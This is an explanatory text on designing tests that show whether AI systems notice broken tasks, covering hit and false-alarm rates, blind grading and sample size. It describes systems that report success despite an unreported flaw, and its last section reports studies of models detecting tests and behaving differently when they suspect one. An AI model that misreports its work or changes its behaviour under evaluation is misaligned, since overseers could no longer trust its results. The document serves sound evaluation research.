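A wrong answer to a broken task suggests that the system missed the flaw, but only if it can solve the sound version of the same task. One correct run may be luck, so Kim and Jung kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every run. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once in three runs, but only 16 every time. To compare two models, a tester should use the task pairs whose sound version both models can solve, since otherwise each model is tested on a different set of flaws.

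The tester has to count false alarms over all the sound tasks, without applying that filter. A system that rejects a sound task hasn't solved it, so dropping the unsolved pairs would also drop every false alarm.

### Hits, false alarms and the sensitivity index

A hit is a flag on a broken task. The sensitivity index, *d*′, combines the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* into one number:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

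The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. In Kraishan's tool-fault experiment, agents treated a silent fault as a problem 58.8% of the time and a normal result as a problem 26.8% of the time, which gives *d*′ = 0.22 − (−0.62) = 0.84. They treated loud faults as a problem 91.3% of the time, which gives *d*′ = 1.98. A system that flags broken and sound tasks equally often has a *d*′ of 0.

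The formula fails for rates of 0% and 100%, where *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of tasks. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With the correction, Yang and Wang's counts give the following values.

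| System | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Sound problems rejected (of 30) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 14 | −0.3 |
| Opus 4.8, offered "cannot solve" | 9 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.8, offered "flawed" | 30 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 4.3 |

The index separates a system's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its willingness to flag, which accuracy alone can't do. Dong and colleagues found that on a test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool and Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions. They also trained some models to act more readily, which didn't significantly change how well the models told the cases apart. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant and fell for those that had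 been too ready.

A new prompt that raises the hit rate may therefore only have made a system more likely to flag any problem, sound or flawed. The "flawed" status seems to have done more than that for Opus 4.8, since *d*′ rose from 1.6 to 3.5. The exact values depend heavily on the correction because there were few false alarms. *d*′ also leaves out the five sound problems that Opus 4.8 no longer solved, so a tester should report the raw counts too.

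Some of the sound tasks in a test should look odd. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI's work, recommends putting true but surprising statements beside the false ones, because a test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion. For format breaks, equivalents might be a crossword whose answer really is MMYY, or log files that contain no errors.

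### Scoring what a system recognises, reports and returns

An evaluator who gives three separate scores instead of a single pass or fail mark can distinguish a system that misses a flaw from one that finds it but still reports success.

| States the flaw? | Status | Values returned | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Cannot solve | None | A flag |
| Yes | Solved | Right for a corrected problem | Unreported repair |
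| Yes | Solved | Based on the impossible state | The flaw had no effect on the answer |
| No | Cannot solve | None | Abstention, perhaps for an unrelated reason |
| No | Solved | Any | Forced answer |

A program can read the status and compare the values with those of the corrected problem and the impossible one. It takes judgement to decide whether a reply states the flaw, so the judge shouldn't be told which system wrote the reply or whether the task was broken. Kraishan's judge, a language model, was given only a tool call, its result and the agent's next message.

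The labels should also be simple. Kraishan first asked the judge to sort agents into those that ignored an oddity, those that acknowledged it, and those that noticed it but explained it away. The judge's agreement with a human was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the judge only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

### Comparing silence, a warning and full disclosure

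The main condition shouldn't mention that tasks may be broken, because users rarely give such a warning. It should still give the system a way to report a problem. Otherwise the test may measure obedience, as when Góral and colleagues told models to reply only with A or B.

Two further conditions help explain the misses. In one, the tester warns the system that some tasks may be faulty. In the other, the tester tells it exactly what has changed but not what to do about it.

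| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Sound task and broken task, both without a warning | The whole cost of the silent break |
| Broken task without and with a warning | The part due to not looking for a break |
| Broken task with a warning and with disclosure | The part due to not finding the break |
| Broken task with disclosure and sound task | The part that remains when the system knows about the break |

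Disclosure works best for tasks the system can still solve another way, like the altered command-line tasks that Singh and colleagues built. It is less useful for a problem with no solution, because it gives away the answer and then tests only whether the system reports what it was told.

The warned condition also needs sound tasks. Yang and Wang's first warning increased rejections for every model that had missed a flaw, but it also increased false alarms for five models. Because that prompt offered the "flawed" status too, neither effect can be attributed to the warning alone.

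Timing can also distort a comparison. The unexplained drop in Opus 5's rejections within about a day was large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a prompt. Alternating the conditions from one call to the next would spread any such change evenly across them.

### Keeping some kinds of break out of development

A developer who sees a system miss contradictory gauge readings can add "check the gauge" to its prompt. The system would then do better on new gauge problems even if it had become no better at noticing other broken assumptions. The tester should therefore withhold whole kinds of broken assumption, not just individual tasks, from everyone who trains the system, writes its prompts or designs its monitors.

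Testers should report results for each kind of flaw separately. An average over 30 problems can hide that most misses involve one kind of flaw, as they did for the three recent Anthropic models. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, since a tester learns less from six variations on one flaw than from six unrelated flaws.

### Checking the grader's own assumptions

A grader can also rely on a false format assumption. If it looks only for the words "cannot solve", it will miss a system that writes "these readings contradict each other" and leaves the answer blank. For this reason, Yang and Wang's grader counts a withheld answer as a rejection. They also discarded any problem whose answer would change under another reasonable reading of the wording.

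Warrier and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by grading what players do in a changed world, so neither people nor models have to describe their understanding in a set format. This works only when noticing a problem leads to a distinctive action. For example, an agent that rereads a file may suspect a problem or may just be thorough.

Before testing any system, a tester can run the grader on invented replies, such as a correct answer in unusual notation, a flag in prose, a flag in a status field, a refusal because the task is too hard, and a forced answer. Audits of well-known tests have found enough wrong answer keys to justify checking the keys too.

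A single AI model isn't a reliable auditor. In *Accepted but Wrong*, a study of software repairs, GPT-5.6-luna judged the rules for a correct repair too strict in 20 of 73 tasks. Three people, including the study's first author, reviewed 40 of the tasks. The model had objected to 11 of those, and the reviewers upheld none of its objections. Claude Opus 5.5 found the rules too strict in none of the 40 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol objected to 13. The researchers then removed the checks that had drawn most of the objections and regraded every repair. No verdict changed, so the disagreement over those checks didn't affect the results.

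### When breaks are rare

Half the tasks in a twin-pair test are broken, but in ordinary use the share may be closer to 1%. Suppose a system catches 90% of broken tasks and raises false alarms on 2% of sound ones. At a 1% share, 10,000 tasks would include 100 broken ones and 9,900 sound ones.

| False-alarm rate | Broken tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
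| 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.2% | 90 | about 20 | 82% |

At the higher rate, more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, so people who receive them may soon stop reading them. Catching every broken task would raise the share of correct flags to only 34%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 82%.

The best threshold for flagging also depends on how common breaks are. When breaks affect 1% of tasks, a sound task is 99 times as likely as a broken one before the system sees any evidence. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the system should flag a task only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear in a broken task as in a sound one. If a miss does 33 times as much harm as a false alarm, a ratio of 3 is enough. In a test where half the tasks are broken and both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 1, so a system tuned to do well on that test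 would flag far too often in ordinary use.

### How little a small test settles

A score of 23 out of 25 is 92%, but the system's true success rate could be much lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed rate *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% interval is

(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*).

With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 25, this is (0.997 ± 0.131) ÷ 1.154, or 75% to 98%. A simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give an impossible upper limit of 103%. Yang and Wang conclude that their 25 sound problems can't rank the seven models that solved between 22 and 25 of them. With 230 correct out of 250, the interval would narrow to between 88% and 95%.

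Small tests are even less informative about false alarms. A system that raises none on 30 sound tasks could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of about 11%. At that rate, if 1% of tasks contain a break and the system catches 90% of those, only 7% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the upper limit to 0.2% would take about 1,900 sound tasks without a false alarm. Sound tasks are often easier to collect than broken ones, so a test can include many more of them than it needs for the pairs.

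Comparing two systems on the same tasks makes better use of a small test, because only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 flawed problems that Sonnet 5 missed, and Sonnet 5 rejected none that Sonnet 5.5 missed. The chance of a split this one-sided, in either direction, is about 1 in 130,000. When Yang and Wang retested Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same 21 pairs, the split was 2 to 0, which would happen by chance half the time. Even a 5 to 0 split would fall just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

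### Aiming a check at the assumption that changed

More tasks don't help if none of them tests the assumption that failed. *Accepted but Wrong* measured this in November 2026, using 60 documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one example, Python's sum() function became more accurate, so its results no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. Adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in the old version and 1.0 in the new one. A check that used only whole numbers would miss the difference, because adding 1, 2 and 3 gives 6 in both versions.

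In the main experiment, each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and judge it on hidden inputs. A release check using typical inputs passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note that described the change cut this to 6.5%, while the share of correct repairs that the check blocked stayed at 1.0%. The rate of wrong repairs passed fell similarly, from 47.1% to 6.1%, for 15 changes that the researchers added after first seeing the effect.

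The 41% figure depends on which wrong repairs are included. In a larger set, typical inputs failed to catch only 27.8%, because most of the added mistakes were obvious. The extra input cut that to 4.5%.

Whoever writes the test inputs doesn't need to know the program. GPT-5.6-luna saw the release note, the requirement and a typical example, but not the code or the hidden inputs. Using up to three of its inputs per task cut the rate to 7.0%. When the researchers kept only the inputs for which the model judged that the old output was still required, the rate was 15.7%, because the model wrongly excluded many inputs that exposed the change. It was safer to get the expected output by running the old program on the old software.

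The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6-luna wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table shows the share of wrong programs that passed the check, among those that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model that wrote the programs | Typical inputs | With the release-note input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

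GPT-5.6-luna wrote only 23 such wrong programs, spread over nine software changes, so its figures are rough. It made fewer mistakes than the other models, but its mistakes were harder to catch. A single input tests only one point in the range of behaviour that changed. In the menu experiments, some wrong repairs passed because a limit was slightly off or a rule was too general. Inputs just above and below the documented limit would test those repairs better. Different inputs also caught different mistakes. Of 297 especially hard-to-detect wrong repairs, 31 passed the release-note input and 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, but only 10 passed both.

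After an update, an agent can use the same approach by reading what changed and trying a case where the result should differ. A tester can also use it to check the test itself, because failing to notice a break isn't evidence of inattention if no available probe would have revealed it.

### When a system suspects a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

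A model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of suspicion. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

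The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers altered models' internal awareness of a test. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In other experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from such remarks sometimes made it behave worse.

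These experiments weren't about format breaks, and suspicion could affect the results in either direction. A model may look harder for a trick if it expects one, but if it thinks it has been given an exercise, it may assume there must be an answer, as the pupils did with the captain problem.

Twin pairs reveal part of this effect. If suspicion makes a model flag more of everything, its false alarms will rise along with its hits. But the break itself can arouse suspicion. During a retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus wrote that someone might have inserted some text as a joke or to test its attention. Only the broken twin contains such a clue, so false alarms on the sound twin can't be used to correct for the suspicion it causes.

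More realistic tests would help. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) took the opening requests from 50 real coding sessions, had a program re-create what followed, and compared the results with the originals. Because the task stays the same, any difference comes from the surroundings.

A tester could pair a piece of real work with a copy that contains one added break, leave most of the other tasks sound, and start a new session for each task so that the system doesn't learn to expect breaks. The tester could then run the same pairs in an obviously artificial setting to estimate how much suspicion changes *d*′, which measures how well the system distinguishes broken tasks from sound ones.
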